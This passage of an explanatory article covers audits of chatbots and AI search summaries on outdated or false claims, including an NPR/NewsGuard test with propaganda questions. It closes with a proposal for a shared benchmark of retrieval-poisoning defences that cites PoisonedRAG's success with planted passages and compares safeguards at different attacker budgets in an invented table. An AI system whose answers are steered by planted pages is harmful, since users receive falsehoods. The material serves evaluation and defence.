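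A single audit can miss such errors. If a chatbot gives an outdated answer on one day in ten, a researcher who asks once has a 90% chance of missing it. Asking on 70 days reduces that chance to 0.9^70, or less than 0.1%, if the days are independent. Repetition also revealed an error in reasoning. Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, without also subtracting the arrivals on 1 August. The arithmetic was correct, and checking only the two source figures would not have revealed the error.

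Corrections published on the web don't always stop models from repeating false claims. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims in circulation, and multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact wrote about it.

NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reports the closest recent test of deliberate falsehoods in live products. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines (numbers from Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026).

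The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though a page of results counted as a failure only if all its relevant links offered false information. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. A user's protection therefore depends heavily on the product, as it depended on the model in the laboratory tests.

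A chatbot's score of 75% on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so small differences between products could be due to chance. The stories may also be easier to debunk than a typical planted page, because false claims about a war attract fact checks that a search can find. Digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield describes a case in which a chatbot found the only existing correction, which was in Turkish.

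These results are compatible with the EBU's less favourable ones because NPR tested whether a product challenged one false story, while the EBU also counted weak sourcing and missing context. NPR asked all its questions in English, and its article cites a study in Nature in which models answered more favourably about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese.

### What the companies say

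NPR's article includes responses from several of the companies. Google disagreed with the method because many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. It also called the questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use. This is a fair objection to treating an audit's failure rate as the risk to an average user, which is

P(user asks such a question) × P(answer fails | user asks it).

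An audit estimates only the second factor. The companies have the search records needed to estimate the first, but they gave no figures for it in their replies to NPR. The EBU has asked AI developers to publish results regularly for each language and market, which would help outsiders check such claims.

Microsoft said that it encourages users to review sources, but few people do so regularly. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%.

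After NPR told Microsoft which questions had produced bad answers, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses, and DuckDuckGo said it continuously fixes answers that users flag. These fixes help anyone who asks the same questions, but they make those questions useless for measuring general progress. Follow-up audits need new questions on comparable subjects, or a company could appear to improve by fixing only the answers that auditors had published.

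### A shared test

Nobody can yet rank the five views from published results, because the test conditions differ. PoisonedRAG succeeded in 97% of cases on Natural Questions with five planted passages per question, while RobustRAG's main tests allowed one planted page among ten results. Xu and colleagues propose a common framework in which researchers could add attacks and defences at each stage of a RAG system and report results in the same format. So far they have published a specification but no working software.

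Such a framework could include a safeguard from each of the five views, but it would need to test more than attacks, because the views also address outdated advice and harmful requests. All systems could search the same saved copies of the web, including copies from just before and just after the Task Force changed its advice on aspirin. A safeguard that blocked planted pages but also delayed the new advice would then lose points for the delay.

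The attackers would know each safeguard and have the same budget, but the organisers should report results for several budgets. Two invented sets of attack success rates show why:

| Safeguard | 1 planted page | 3 planted pages | 6 planted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site filter | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Vote among ten documents | 2% | 10% | 90% |

The vote is safer than the filter against an attacker with up to three pages, but less safe against one with six. A page on a respected site costs far more to obtain than one on a new site, so the organisers could record the money and time each attack requires as well as the number of pages. They should also keep some questions secret until the attackers have finished, so that the test covers unknown future questions, which Xu and colleagues found defenders neglect.

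The organisers would first test each safeguard against prepared attacks and then against adaptive ones. If the safeguards ranked the same in both tests, published results would be a useful guide to choosing between them, even if they understated the failure rates. Otherwise, developers would have to rely on adaptive tests. A monthly round of new questions on the live web could then show whether the ranking also holds in use.

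Companies could enter commercial products without revealing their code, but attackers would know less about those products than about open systems. The organisers would need to report results for the two groups separately, because a closed product could do better just by keeping its defences secret.
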